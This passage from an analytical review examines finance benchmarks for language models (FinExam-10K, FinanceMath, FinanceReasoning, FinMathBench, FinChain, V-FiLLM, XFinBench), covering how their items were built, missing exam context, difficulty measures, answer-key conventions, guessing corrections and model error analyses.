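The researchers started with 15,199 questions and dropped those without an explanation of the answer, which left 13,715. Removing duplicates left 10,345. They also set aside 147 written-answer questions from Level III. Nearly half of the final items come from CFA Level I, so the overall score depends heavily on the easiest CFA level. The researchers published 5,110 items and keep the other 5,088 private for a leaderboard.

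Three reviewers with training in finance or a quantitative field checked the questions, options, answer keys and explanations. The lead curator then went through every item again. The reviewers accepted 95.4% of items without substantive changes and corrected the answer keys for 36.

The review's coverage was thorough, but the reviewers were least qualified for the top exam levels. The person who checked CFA Levels II and III had passed Level II and was preparing for Level III. The FRM reviewer had passed Part I and was preparing for Part II. The lead curator had passed CFA Level I. The answer keys for the hardest material therefore depend on the original sources and on people who had not yet passed the exam in question.

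### Difficulty bands

Lin and colleagues define difficulty by how many models answer an item correctly. Their panel has 17 models, of which they reached ten through online services and ran seven on their own hardware. For each item, they calculate

*s* = ½ × (share of the 10 online models that are correct + share of the 7 local models that are correct)

An item is Easy if *s* is at least 2/3, Hard if it is at most 1/3, and Medium otherwise. This gives 6,578 Easy, 2,183 Medium and 1,437 Hard items.

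The researchers average the two groups' scores so that the larger group doesn't dominate, which gives each local model more weight than each online model. If six online models and no local models answer an item correctly, *s* is ½ × (0.6 + 0) = 0.3, and the item is Hard. A simple average over all 17 models would be 6/17, or 0.35, and the item would be Medium. The two methods agree on 95.8% of items.

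Each model's score on the Hard items uses difficulty bands recalculated without that model, so its own mistakes don't help decide which items count as hard. The bands still measure what is hard for this panel of models, and no human candidates took the test.

### Scores by exam

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 85.29%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at 84.75%. Lower in the ranking, the order partly reflects the models' reasoning settings. GPT-5.5 scored 73.85% with reasoning switched off, behind the older reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 79.75%. Gemini ran at a low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at a high one.

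The best score on Level II was only 71.74%, although GPT-5 had scored 94.3% on Level II mock exams the year before and several older models had scored above 85%. It would be surprising if newer models had become so much worse at the same exam.

### Questions without their cases

The benchmark's format explains most of this. When Lin and colleagues split vignette-based material into separate questions, many lost the case or table they depended on.

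Callanan and colleagues reprint a sample question on the cash earnings per share of a property trust, with $6.80, $7.16 and $8.43 as options. Candidates need the trust's accounts to calculate the answer and can only guess without them.

Lin and colleagues restored missing material where they could find it and flagged the items that remained incomplete. They report separate scores for the 7,625 context-complete items, which contain all the information needed to answer them. They don't give the number of complete items for each exam, but readers can calculate it from the percentages, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on the incomplete items.

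| Exam | Items | Share complete | Gemini, all items | Gemini, complete items | Gemini, incomplete items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level I | 4,763 | 84% | 91.0% | 98.1% | 52% |
| CFA Level II | 2,215 | 45% | 71.7% | 93.9% | 53% |
| CFA Level III | 653 | 66% | 77.8% | 90.5% | 53% |
| FRM Part I | 1,652 | 87% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 60% |
| FRM Part II | 915 | 79% | 83.9% | 91.0% | 57% |
| All | 10,198 | 75% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 54% |

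Gemini scored about equally poorly on incomplete items from all three CFA levels. Level II stands out because more than half of its items are incomplete. On the complete Level II items, Gemini scored 93.9%, almost the same as the best Level II results from 2025.

The comparison still involves different models, but GPT-4o appears in both studies, in versions released about three months apart. It scored 71.6% on the Level II mock exams that Patel and colleagues used, where every question came with its case. On FinExam-10K, it scored 73.7% on the complete Level II items and 56.8% on all Level II items, including those with missing cases. This is strong evidence that the complete items are about as hard as ordinary mock questions and that the missing cases caused the low scores.

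The missing cases also undermine one of the benchmark's main findings. Every model did worse on Level II than on Level III, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that later exams aren't always harder for models. But on complete items alone, 14 of the 17 models did better on Level II. Level II looked unusually hard mainly because it was missing the most context.

### How far to trust the higher scores

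The scores on complete items are probably a little too high. Calculation questions often depend on a table, so they were more likely to be missing essential information. Among Hard items, questions with numerical options make up 46% of the incomplete items and only 6% of the complete ones. Dropping incomplete items therefore removes many calculations, some of which would be difficult even with the table.

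The filter may also have removed too much. The researchers first checked 90 items by hand, 30 from each difficulty band, and used the results to calibrate a procedure for labelling the rest. The lead curator then rechecked all the Hard items.

| Difficulty band | Incomplete in the hand-checked sample | Incomplete according to the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3% | 10% |
| Medium | 17% | 39% |
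| Hard | 57% | 74% |

The final shares are higher than the sample makes plausible, which is at most 34% for Medium items and 73% for Hard items. Some complete items may therefore be mislabeled. If these were mostly items that models got wrong, removing them raised the scores. The best test would be to restore the missing tables and cases and give the models the same questions again.

Neither problem is likely to account for most of the 22-point gap, especially since the mock exams with intact cases give similar results. The 93.9% is a much better estimate of how the best models do on Level II questions than the 71.7%, though it may be a few points too high.

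Gemini answered over half of the incomplete questions correctly, whereas guessing would get a third of CFA items and a quarter of FRM items right. The reason for this is less clear. Some questions may contain enough clues to rule out an option or need only part of the missing case. Others may have been in its training data. In any case, correct answers to incomplete questions are poor evidence of reasoning.

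### The hard items

The same problem affects the benchmark's lowest scores, because 1,065 of the 1,437 Hard items are incomplete. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the Hard items, 34.68%, which is barely better than guessing. On the 372 complete ones, it scored 54.57%.

These items still seem difficult for the models. They make up about 5% of the complete items but over half of Gemini's mistakes on complete items. Questions from CFA Level III and FRM Part II are almost twice as common among them as in the full benchmark. CFA Level II questions have the largest share of Hard items in the full set but are less common here than expected, which is another sign that missing cases had made Level II look harder than it is.

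Only three models scored above the 30.4% expected from guessing on the complete Hard items, and GPT-4o scored 12.9%. The scores are low partly because items were labeled Hard when most models got them wrong. For these 372 items, the researchers kept the original bands, which were based partly on each model's own answers. Models also often chose the same wrong option, which pushes scores below chance, and some of the answer keys could be wrong. The Hard band is useful for finding questions that deserve a closer look, but it can't show how a model compares with a human candidate.

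### Exams from other countries

Other collections cover more exams in less detail. *FIRE* (2026) combines about 14,000 questions from financial certifications with 3,000 based on practical scenarios. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) has 3,993 items, including questions modelled on the CFA and tasks in technical analysis. Lin and colleagues note that such collections give only coarse information about exam level, making it hard to tell whether a model struggles with, say, the second CFA level or the third.

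Two large Chinese benchmarks include questions for Chinese professional qualifications. *FinEval* (2023) covers finance, economics, accounting and certification exams, and *CFinBench* (2024) adds financial practice and law. They test knowledge that international exams mostly leave out, such as Chinese tax law.

Differences in national rules make it hard to compare scores across these benchmarks. For example, US accounting rules let a company assume that it sells its newest inventory first when it calculates its costs, but Chinese and international standards don't. The correct answer to a question about which methods are allowed therefore depends on the country, and a model trained mostly on American material could get the Chinese version wrong despite understanding all the methods.

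If a model scores 90% on the CFA and 70% on a Chinese accounting exam, the lower score may be due to weaker knowledge of Chinese rules, weaker Chinese comprehension or a harder exam. Translating the questions would rule out only the language explanation. To isolate the effect of national rules, researchers would need matched questions that use the same facts and calculations but specify different countries' rules.

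## How are new finance problems written or generated?

Benchmark makers who use textbooks and mock exams depend on questions other people wrote, and a model may have seen some of them in training. Several teams have therefore made new problems. Some had experts write them, others had experts correct a language model's drafts, and the most automated projects used a program to assemble problems from templates or formulas. Automation lets benchmark makers set the number of steps in a problem but narrows the range of questions they can write.

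### FinanceMath: problems by experts

Zhao and colleagues built FinanceMath around a list of finance terms. They collected articles from Wikipedia, had GPT-3.5 condense each into a one-paragraph definition and had GPT-4 turn any formulas into Python code. Annotators later added 123 terms they needed for their questions. The finished knowledge bank has 864 terms, and 57.4% of them include a formula.

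For each suitable term, an annotator wrote a question with a numerical answer. Annotators could adapt a problem from a textbook or website if they changed both the wording and the numbers. They also had to search Google for each question and check that nothing similar appeared on the first page of results. The team rewarded annotators for including tables, and 482 of the 1,200 problems have them.

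More than half of the problems (674) are adaptations. The Google search is a weak check on these because searching for the new wording is unlikely to turn up the original problem. A model that has memorized the original's solution method could still apply it to new numbers.

Annotators wrote each solution as a short Python program that names every quantity and calculates the answer line by line. The annotation software ran the program to confirm that it produced a number. This test caught broken code but not wrong formulas, so a second annotator checked the solution's logic, the question and its linked terms.

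In 2024, GPT-4o had the best chain-of-thought score on the 1,000 test problems, at 60.9%. In *FinanceReasoning*, Tang, E and colleagues (2025) corrected some of the wording and answers in the other 200 problems, then reported a score of 83.5% on them for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

### FinanceReasoning: drafts by a model

Tang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the first drafts of their new problems. They collected 6,138 articles from Investopedia, an online finance encyclopedia, and GPT-4o extracted the calculations in them as Python functions. After expert review, the team had a library of 3,133 functions. They chose 1,250 of these, favouring complex calculations and less common topics, and GPT-4o wrote problems and solution programs based on them.

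Two graduate students reviewed each problem, and two holders of the CFA qualification settled any disagreements. The work took ten people three months and produced 908 new problems. Assuming GPT-4o wrote one problem per function, the team kept about 73% of its problems.

One problem in the benchmark concerns a hedge fund that starts the year with $120 million and earns 35%. The manager charges a fee of 2% of the year-end value, plus an incentive fee of 20% of what remains above a 5% hurdle. The investor's net return takes four steps:

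| Quantity | Calculation ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 120 × 1.35 | 162.00 |
| Management fee | 0.02 × 162 | 3.24 |
| Incentive fee | 0.20 × (162 − 3.24 − 120 × 1.05) | 6.55 |
| Net return | 162 − 3.24 − 6.55 − 120 | 32.21 |

A program like this can hide a choice of convention. The problem describes the 5% as the "hurdle rate before incentive fee collection starts", which could also mean that once the fund clears the hurdle, the manager takes 20% of the whole profit, leaving the investor with $31.01 million. Running the program can't reveal this ambiguity, so a reviewer has to notice it.

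The full benchmark also includes 1,330 revised problems from older datasets. Tang and colleagues sorted all 2,238 problems by the length and complexity of their solution programs. OpenAI's o1 did best on the 238 hard problems, scoring 89.1% with program-of-thought prompting. GPT-4o scored 88.1% on the easy problems and 83.6% on the hard ones with the same prompting, compared with 86.8% and 65.6% with chain-of-thought prompting.

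### FinMathBench: problems from linked formulas

Tang and colleagues used program length as a rough measure of difficulty after the problems had been written. *FinMathBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead set the number of formulas each problem would need in advance. It began with 148 finance formulas, and for each one, experts recorded the variables, their units and their allowed ranges, and wrote a script to calculate the usual result.

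A program then picks random values, runs the script and tries again if any value is out of range. It hides one value, which becomes the correct answer. For simple interest, the formula is interest = principal × rate × time, so 20,000 yuan at 4% for three years earns 2,400 yuan. Hiding the interest gives the usual question of how much interest the money earns. Hiding the rate instead gives a question about what rate would earn 2,400 yuan, with 4% as the correct answer. This method produced 424 questions from 148 formulas.

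DeepSeek-R1 phrased the questions in Chinese and added irrelevant finance terms as distractors. Experts judged 402 of the 424 questions (94.8%) correct and fixed the others.

To make longer problems, a program joins these questions in a directed graph. Each formula is a point, with an arrow to the formula that uses its result. The arrows never form a loop, so there is always an order in which to solve the formulas. For example, the investor might spend the 2,400 yuan of interest on fund units at 1.20 yuan each, and the fund might pay a dividend of 0.15 yuan per unit. The only answer required is the total dividend.

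| Step | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principal × rate × time | 20,000 × 0.04 × 3 | 2,400 yuan |
| 2 | Amount invested / price per unit | 2,400 / 1.20 | 2,000 units |
| 3 | Units × dividend per unit | 2,000 × 0.15 | 300 yuan |

The problem gives neither the interest nor the number of units, so the solver has to calculate both before calculating the dividend. The program by He and colleagues links formulas by finding an input to one that has the same unit as the result of another. Here, the amount invested and the interest are both in yuan.

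A problem with three formulas doesn't always have three dependent steps. If the investor had two deposits and the problem asked for their total interest, the solver could calculate the two interest payments in either order, and the longest chain would have only two steps. Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues (2026) caution in *RiskReason* that the count also depends on how finely the makers divide the graph into steps. Writing steps 2 and 3 above as one formula would reduce the original problem to two steps.

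He and colleagues tested 40 models. The table gives chain-of-thought scores for two of them, along with the scores expected if each model made errors on each formula independently, at the same rate as on single-formula problems. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 88.4% on single-formula problems, so its expected score on two-formula problems is 0.884² = 78.1%.

| Formulas | Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expected | GPT-4o | Expected |
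|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 424 | 88.4% | – | 72.9% | – |
| 2 | 271 | 77.0% | 78.1% | 51.3% | 53.1% |
| 3 | 194 | 69.6% | 69.1% | 46.9% | 38.7% |
| 4 | 57 | 42.1% | 61.1% | 14.0% | 28.2% |

On problems with up to three formulas, the models did about as well as expected or better, so the decline can be explained by each added step giving a model another chance to go wrong. With four formulas, both models did much worse than expected. Because only 57 problems have four formulas, Gemini's score is uncertain by about 13 points either way, but its shortfall is larger than that. The limit of 16,000 tokens per answer may be part of the cause, since He and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes ran out of tokens before they finished calculating.

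Linking formulas may also cause mistakes of its own. When GPT-4o wrote programs, it failed about 114 of the three-formula problems, including 58 whose three parts it had all solved separately. In those 58, it most often used a wrong formula, and next most often picked the wrong number from the text. However, He and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary between attempts, so GPT-4o might have failed some of the parts too on a second try.

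With chain-of-thought prompting, all 40 models were less accurate when the hidden variable was not the usual one, for example, when they had to solve for the rate instead of the interest. Textbook exercises that always ask for the interest would not reveal this weakness. He and colleagues suspect that training data contain many more examples of the usual calculation.

### FinChain: checking each step

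In the dividend example, a final answer of 432 yuan would show only that the solver made a mistake somewhere. If the answer had also included 2,400 yuan of interest and 2,880 units, it would be clear that the solver had multiplied by the unit price instead of dividing by it.

*FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) generates problems from templates, with five templates for each of 58 topics in 12 areas of finance. Each template fixes the wording and the method, draws names and numbers at random, and calculates every intermediate result. The average number of steps rises from 2.0 in the basic templates to 3.9 in the advanced ones. The benchmark has 2,900 problems, ten from each of the 290 templates.

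To score a solution, the researchers compare its steps with those of the template. For each pair of steps they calculate

*similarity of meaning* × *match*

A language-processing model estimates similarity from the wording, on a scale from 0 to 1. Match is 1 if the two results differ by no more than 5%, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm then pairs up the steps in order, allowing for extra or missing ones. The total score, called ChainEval, gives 90% of the weight to the step score and 10% to the final answer.

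The 5% tolerance lets some wrong methods through. If a solver wrongly used compound interest in the dividend example, the interest would be 2,497 yuan, the number of units 2,081 and the dividend 312 yuan. Each result is 4.1% too high, so all three would count as matches.

Xie and colleagues chose a 5% tolerance because auditors often treat smaller differences as immaterial. The tolerance also allows for rounding in the templates. One published template, about a savings account with an extra deposit, rounds the interest rate per period to four decimal places. Suppose someone saves $5,000 for five years at 3.05% a year, compounded monthly, and adds $1,000 after two years. The exact interest is $918.28, but the template gives $902.13 because it rounds the monthly rate from 0.254% to 0.25%. With a 0.5% tolerance, the exact answer would count as wrong.

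To test ChainEval, finance experts rated the reasoning in 100 answers from five models. The correlation between their rankings and ChainEval's was 0.655, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For ROUGE-L, a standard measure of text overlap, the correlation was only 0.434. But the experts' ratings of the reasoning had a correlation of over 0.94 with their ratings of the final answers. Checking the steps may therefore add little to checking the answers when ranking models, and its main use is to find where a solution went wrong.

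GPT-4.1 had the most correct final answers, 84.7%, and GPT-5 had 82.0%. GPT-5-mini had the best ChainEval score, only 67.2%. This doesn't mean that a third of its steps were wrong, because a correct step in different words scores less than 1. If every step were correct with an average similarity of 0.65, the total would be 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1, or 68.5%.

Final-answer accuracy fell on the advanced problems even for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it fell more steeply for smaller models. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.0% of final answers right, while DeepSeek-V3.1 got 84.3%, but R1's low score looks like an artefact of the test. R1 tends to reason at length, and the test's 4,096-token limit may have cut off many of its answers.

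### V-FiLLM: setting the depth

*V-FiLLM* (Larsen, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) generates questions about tables of company accounts. Each question comes from a tree of calculations that starts from figures in the table. For operating income, the tree first subtracts the cost of goods sold from revenue to get gross profit, then subtracts operating expenses. The tree's depth is the number of operations that must be done in sequence, which here is two. The question names only "operating income", so the solver has to know the formula.

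The generator can also make a tree broader without making it deeper. A chain of three operations uses four figures from the table, while a fully branched tree of the same depth uses eight figures and seven operations. With the broader tree, the solver has to keep track of several intermediate results at once.

Larsen and colleagues tested two models on 100 questions at each depth, using simplified tables for invented companies.

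| Depth | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| 4 | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 89.7% |
| 6 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 7 | 53.0% | 72.0% |
| 8 | 26.0% | 55.0% |

Accuracy dropped sharply after six steps, but both models did worse on one-step questions than on four-step ones, so something other than the number of steps must make some questions hard. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that turning a tree into English sometimes produces ambiguous wording, and a sentence that nests eight operations would be hard for anyone to follow. They report no human scores that would show how much of the drop comes from the wording.

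The results are also hard to reconcile. On a separate set of 250 questions with depths from zero to five, Gemma-31B scored 97.6%, higher than at any single depth in the table. The separate set must have been easier, but the researchers don't explain why. They also describe a second type of table, modelled on US companies' quarterly reports, as synthetic in one place and real in another. Gemma-31B's accuracy on those tables fell from 98% at two steps to 70% at three, but it is unclear whether this result applies to real reports.

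In another version of the test, the model answers a series of smaller questions, such as calculating gross profit and then operating income. This raised the score of the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 55.2% to 86.8%, which suggests that it could do most of the calculations but had trouble organising them. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score fell from 95.6% to 88.0%.

Larsen and colleagues also altered parts of the tables that the questions didn't need. In the simplified tables, blanking out irrelevant figures cut Gemma-31B's score to 59%, and imitating scanning errors cut it to 72%. Missing data lowered scores more than scanning errors did for both models on both types of table, although Larsen and colleagues conclude the opposite.

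### Cost and errors

Generating problems saves the most expert time when checked work can be reused. In FinMathBench, experts described 148 formulas and reviewed 424 short problems, and a program combined these into 522 longer ones. V-FiLLM's generator can produce any number of questions without further annotation, whereas every new FinanceMath problem needs an author and a reviewer.

Reusing a template also repeats its mistakes, whereas a mistake in a single problem written by an expert usually affects only that problem. Experts found and corrected faults in 29 of FinChain's 290 templates, such as inconsistent units or the wrong formula. Each fault would otherwise have appeared in all ten versions of a problem. Other faults may remain, because only one expert reviewed each template, apart from 20 that the whole group checked together.

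### Realism and coverage

Random numbers can make a problem implausible. One FinMathBench question gives a fund subscription fee of 0.1089, or 10.89%, although such fees are normally below 5%. Of the 34 models that mentioned the fee, 11 changed it to 0.1089%. He et al. consider this a dangerous habit because extreme values do occur in financial crises. They are right that a model shouldn't silently change its inputs. But an analyst might well suspect a missing percent sign and ask, and a test that accepts only a number gives no credit for asking.

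The sources of the formulas determine which parts of finance a benchmark covers. FinMathBench has 44 accounting formulas and 27 insurance formulas but only eight for securities, which are central to the CFA exams. V-FiLLM uses basic accounting concepts such as net income and current assets, so even its deepest questions require less knowledge of finance than many one-step questions about derivatives. FinChain covers more areas of finance but follows US conventions, and *RusFinChain* (2026) adapts its method to Russian.

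Tang and colleagues estimate that FinanceReasoning covers 67.8% of the financial calculations in their encyclopedia, compared with 18.9% for the 200 public FinanceMath problems. The comparison favours FinanceReasoning because it has 11 times as many problems and takes many of them from that encyclopedia.

### Freshness

Templates make it easy to replace a test once its answers have leaked. Xie and colleagues call their data generation "contamination-free" for this reason. New numbers stop a model from repeating a memorised answer, but the wording and method stay the same. The templates are also public, so a developer could generate thousands of practice problems from them.

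Larsen and colleagues similarly trained a small model on 608 solutions from their own generator, and its score on 90 other generated questions rose from 73 correct to 77. The gain is too small to prove much, especially since they used the same 90 questions to pick the best of several training settings. Developers with more data and larger models might see larger gains.

FinanceMath protects its test set by keeping the answers to 1,000 problems private, but its makers would have to pay experts again to replace those problems. FinanceReasoning lacks this protection because all its problems and solutions are public.

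### What templates leave out

A template accepts only one method and one convention, even where a person could defend another. In one FinChain problem, GPT-5-mini rounded 175.5 credits down to 175 and calculated a rebate of $355.25. Reviewers marked this as an error because the template uses the fraction, though whether anyone can claim half a credit would depend on the scheme's rules. In another problem, the model calculated a change as the new value minus the old one, as most people would, but the template subtracts in the opposite order.

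Generated problems also reveal part of the solution method. When FinMathBench links two formulas, the problem text labels the missing quantity and states that it "needs to be calculated through other steps". The solver still has to choose the right formulas, but doesn't have to discover that the two calculations are connected.

FinChain's bigger omission is judgement. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out qualitative questions, such as how to assess a risk. A template can test whether a model discounts a company's cash flows correctly at 9%, but it can't easily test whether 9% is a sensible rate for that company, because the answer depends on evidence and arguments that the template's writers would have to anticipate.

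## What separates knowledge-heavy from calculation-heavy problems?

A knowledge-heavy finance problem is hard because the solver must know a concept, rule or convention that the question doesn't explain, while a calculation-heavy one is hard because the solver must carry out many dependent steps exactly. One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving the solver the right formula with the numbers filled in, which would make a knowledge-heavy problem easy.

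Most problems require both knowledge and calculation, and the answer format is a poor guide to how much of each. One XFinBench calculation problem lists nine figures for a gravel company and asks for its operating cash flow, the cash its business brings in. The solver needs only four of them: $162,000 in sales, minus $93,000 in costs, $5,100 in other expenses and $14,820 in taxes, which leaves $49,080. The arithmetic is trivial, but a solver who doesn't know that this measure leaves out interest might also subtract the $16,500 of interest and get $32,580.

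### Where two problems can go wrong

FinanceMath's question on proportionate consolidation depends almost entirely on knowledge. Company A raises its stake in Company B from a passive 15% to 50%, and the solver must find the change in A's liabilities, which varies greatly with the accounting rule used.

| What the solver adds to A's own liabilities | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Half of B's liabilities in 2019 (correct) | (900 + 0.5 × 650) − 1,200 | 25 |
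| All of B's liabilities in 2019 | (900 + 650) − 1,200 | 350 |
| Nothing in either year | 900 − 1,200 | −300 |
| 15% of B's in 2018 and half in 2019 | 1,225 − (1,200 + 0.15 × 600) | −65 |

None of these calculations is hard. Zhao and colleagues show a model's wrong answer of 1,200, which is just A's liabilities in 2018.

FinanceReasoning's hedge fund problem has more steps, but its answer can also depend on one convention. If the incentive fee applies only to profit above the $6 million hurdle, as in the answer key, the fee is 0.20 × (38.76 − 6) = $6.55 million, and the investor earns $32.21 million. If it applies to all the profit, the fee is 0.20 × 38.76 = $7.75 million, and the investor earns $31.01 million.

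The two answers differ by $1.20 million, which is 20% of the hurdle. Tang and colleagues allow an error of only 0.2%, so a solver who uses the second reading gets no credit, even if the arithmetic is correct.

A similar disagreement appears in a CFA Level III question that Patel and colleagues use as an example of a calculation error by GPT-5. A private equity fund raises $200 million, returns $150 million to investors after five years and runs for another five. Its manager receives 20% of the profit above a simple 8% annual hurdle. The answer key applies the hurdle to the full $200 million for all ten years, which gives $160 million. GPT-5 applied it to $200 million for the first five years ($80 million) and to the remaining $50 million for the last five ($20 million), which gives $100 million. It also started from a profit of $260 million, whereas the key uses $240 million.

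GPT-5's fee was therefore 0.20 × (260 − 100) = $32 million, and the answer key's was 0.20 × (240 − 160) = $16 million. Each calculation is correct under its own assumptions. The key's profit figure is also hard to explain, because the numbers in the case give $300 million before management fees and $260 million after them. The example looks more like a dispute over conventions, and possibly a faulty key, than a calculation error.

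### Measuring difficulty by program length

Tang and colleagues sort their problems by a formula based on the solution program:

*rc* = ln(max(*o*, 1)) + ln(max(*l* + *p*, 1))

Here *o* is the number of operators, such as plus and minus signs, *l* the number of lines and *p* the number of pairs of parentheses. The average score is 1.69 for Easy problems, 3.00 for Medium and 4.88 for Hard. Tang and colleagues' function for the hedge fund calculation has 11 operators, seven lines after its heading and six pairs of parentheses, so its score is ln 11 + ln 13 = 4.96, close to the Hard average.

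The formula leaves out how obscure the required knowledge is. A one-line program for the consolidation problem, 900 + 0.5 × 650 − 1,200, has three operators and scores ln 3 + ln 1 = 1.10, well below the Easy average. A program that wrongly multiplied B's liabilities by 1 instead of 0.5 would get the same score.

The score also depends on programming style. With the same finance and arithmetic, it rises to ln 3 + ln 7 = 3.04, just above the Medium average, if the programmer puts each of the four inputs on its own line and uses three more lines to calculate and return the answer.

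Even so, longer programs seem to require more knowledge. Tang and colleagues examined 80 problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong when it wrote programs, and sorted the causes as follows.

| Cause | Easy (20 failures) | Medium (20) | Hard (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the problem | 35% | 25% | 20% |
| Used the wrong formula | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Took the wrong number from the problem | 15% | 5% | 7.5% |
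| Calculated incorrectly | 45% | 40% | 37.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 failed 10.8% of Easy problems and 14.7% of Hard ones. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table suggests that it used a wrong formula in about 0.5% of Easy problems and 5% of Hard ones, while it made calculation errors in about 5% of both. Wrong formulas were probably more common in Hard problems because longer programs combine more formulas, which gives the model more chances to pick a wrong one.

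These are rough estimates, since only one of the 20 Easy failures involved a wrong formula. The calculation category is also broad. A computer ran the programs, so many of these errors probably involved rounding, units, percentages or signs.

### Correcting XFinBench for guessing

Models score much higher on XFinBench's knowledge items than on its calculations, but guessing may explain part of the gap. Most of the knowledge items are true-or-false statements, which a solver can guess correctly half the time, whereas the calculations are almost impossible to guess.

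There is a standard correction for this. Suppose a solver knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses the rest, with a probability *c* of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so

*k* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

The table applies this to Zhang and colleagues' results for the September 2024 preview of o1 and for human experts. The calculation scores allow an error of 0.5%.

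| Task | Chance | o1 | o1, corrected | Experts | Experts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 87.6% | 75.2% | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Multiple choice without images | 33.3% | 94.0% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 88.2% |
| Calculation without a table | About 0% | 62.0% | 62.0% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Calculation with a table | About 0% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

o1 scored 25.6 points higher on true-or-false statements than on calculations without a table before the correction, and 13.2 points higher after it. The experts' gap shrank from 13.3 points to 4.2, and they did slightly better on calculations with a table than on statements.

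The correction changes multiple-choice scores much less, and o1's is still 29 points above its score on calculations without a table. The correction assumes that solvers either know an answer or guess at random. A solver who can rule out one wrong option will guess better than chance, so the corrected multiple-choice scores may still be too high.

The experts may also have led on calculations because they were allowed ordinary calculators and ten minutes per problem, while o1, with chain-of-thought prompting, had to do the arithmetic in text. The 15.6-point gap on calculations without a table may therefore reflect the difference in tools as much as a difference in financial reasoning.

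Zhang and colleagues also report scores for their five capability labels, which combine items with different answer formats. Weighting each format's chance score by its share of the items approximately corrects these scores for chance.

| Capability | o1 | o1, corrected | Experts | Experts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology understanding | 88.9% | 80% | 91.0% | 84% |
| Temporal reasoning | 59.1% | 57% | 79.5% | 79% |
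| Future forecasting | 74.7% | 66% | 86.2% | 81% |
| Scenario planning | 60.1% | 58% | 75.8% | 75% |
| Numerical modelling | 66.5% | 66% | 78.0% | 78% |

After correcting for guessing, the experts' scores are fairly even, while o1's vary by more than 20 points. Guessing therefore explains much of the experts' apparent advantage on terminology but only part of o1's. o1 was weakest on temporal reasoning, where nearly 90% of items are calculations.

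At least one temporal reasoning item has a different problem. It gives the price of a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price, and asks for the present value of a profit. The other figures imply the matching put option is worth $2.51, and the answer key of $0.49 makes sense only if the put sells for $3, which the item doesn't give. Experts faced the same pool of items, so flaws like this probably don't explain why o1 trailed them.

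### Reading the models' working

A wrong number alone doesn't show whether the solver chose a bad formula or miscalculated. To find out, researchers have to read the working.

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues classified the errors in 50 FinanceMath problems that Meta's Llama-3-70B got wrong. The model misjudged the financial knowledge it needed in 27, reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong in 19, and misread a table in three. Llama-3-70B scored 31.5% on the 200 problems the sample came from, so these shares imply knowledge errors in about 37% of the 200 and arithmetic errors in about 26%. DeepSeek-R1 has since scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the same problems, so the figures describe an older generation of models.

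One knowledge error involved a country's gross domestic product. The table listed, in trillions of dollars, consumption of 20.0, government spending of 4.2, gross investment of 6.0, exports of 1.8 and imports of 2.2. The answer is 20.0 + 4.2 + 6.0 + 1.8 − 2.2 = 29.8. The table also gave 1.9 for capital consumption, the wear on existing equipment. The model subtracted this from investment, which would lower the total to 27.9. The subtraction was easy, but gross domestic product doesn't deduct capital consumption.

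For XFinBench, Zhang and colleagues had annotators examine 400 of o1's calculations. In 55.2%, the reasoning was correct and free of both rounding errors and misused formulas. Rounding errors often appeared in otherwise sound solutions, while misused formulas were more common when the reasoning was wrong. The annotators looked for formulas that differed from those in the linked knowledge-bank entries, so they may have marked some valid alternatives as misuse.

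An option-pricing problem shows how a tiny slip can ruin a correct method. A share costs $40 and will be worth either $42 or $38 in a month. The annual interest rate is 8%, and the task is to value the right to buy the share for $39. This right will be worth $3 or nothing. With the discount factor *v* = e^(−0.08/12) = 0.99336, its value today is

3 × (1 − 0.95*v*) / (1.05 − 0.95) = $1.69

GPT-4o used this formula, which the researchers had included in the prompt, but answered $1.706. A discount factor of about 0.9928 would produce that result. That factor is only 0.06% too low, but the formula subtracts 0.95*v*, a number close to 1, from 1. Because the remainder is small, the error grows to 1% of the answer, twice the tolerance.

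Zhang and colleagues classify this error as over-reliance on the supplied formula and suggest a simpler calculation. But both methods give $1.69 when calculated correctly, so an arithmetic error is the more likely cause. Such disagreements are a good reason not to read too much into small differences between error categories.

### Reading charts

Some XFinBench questions require reading a chart, which adds a difficulty separate from financial knowledge and calculation. In one, the solver has to pick the line that shows the profit from a put option that costs $4 and gives the right to sell a share at $60. The profit is −$4 if the share ends at or above $60, and rises as the price falls below that, reaching zero at $56. A model may describe this pattern correctly and still pick the wrong line.

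GPT-4o scored 91.5% on Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions without images and 65.3% on those with images. The experts' scores fell less, from 92.1% to 81.1%. Corrected for guessing, GPT-4o's scores are 87% without images and 48% with them, and the experts' are 88% and 72%.

Annotators found that 35 of 100 GPT-4o answers to image questions misread where curves lay or crossed. In 24 of the 100, the reasoning was otherwise correct. Answers can also be right by luck, as when GPT-4o misread an intersection and misunderstood the supply of bonds but still chose the correct option. GPT-4o is a 2024 model and the benchmark has only 146 image questions, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models read charts.

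### Ethics becomes harder than calculation

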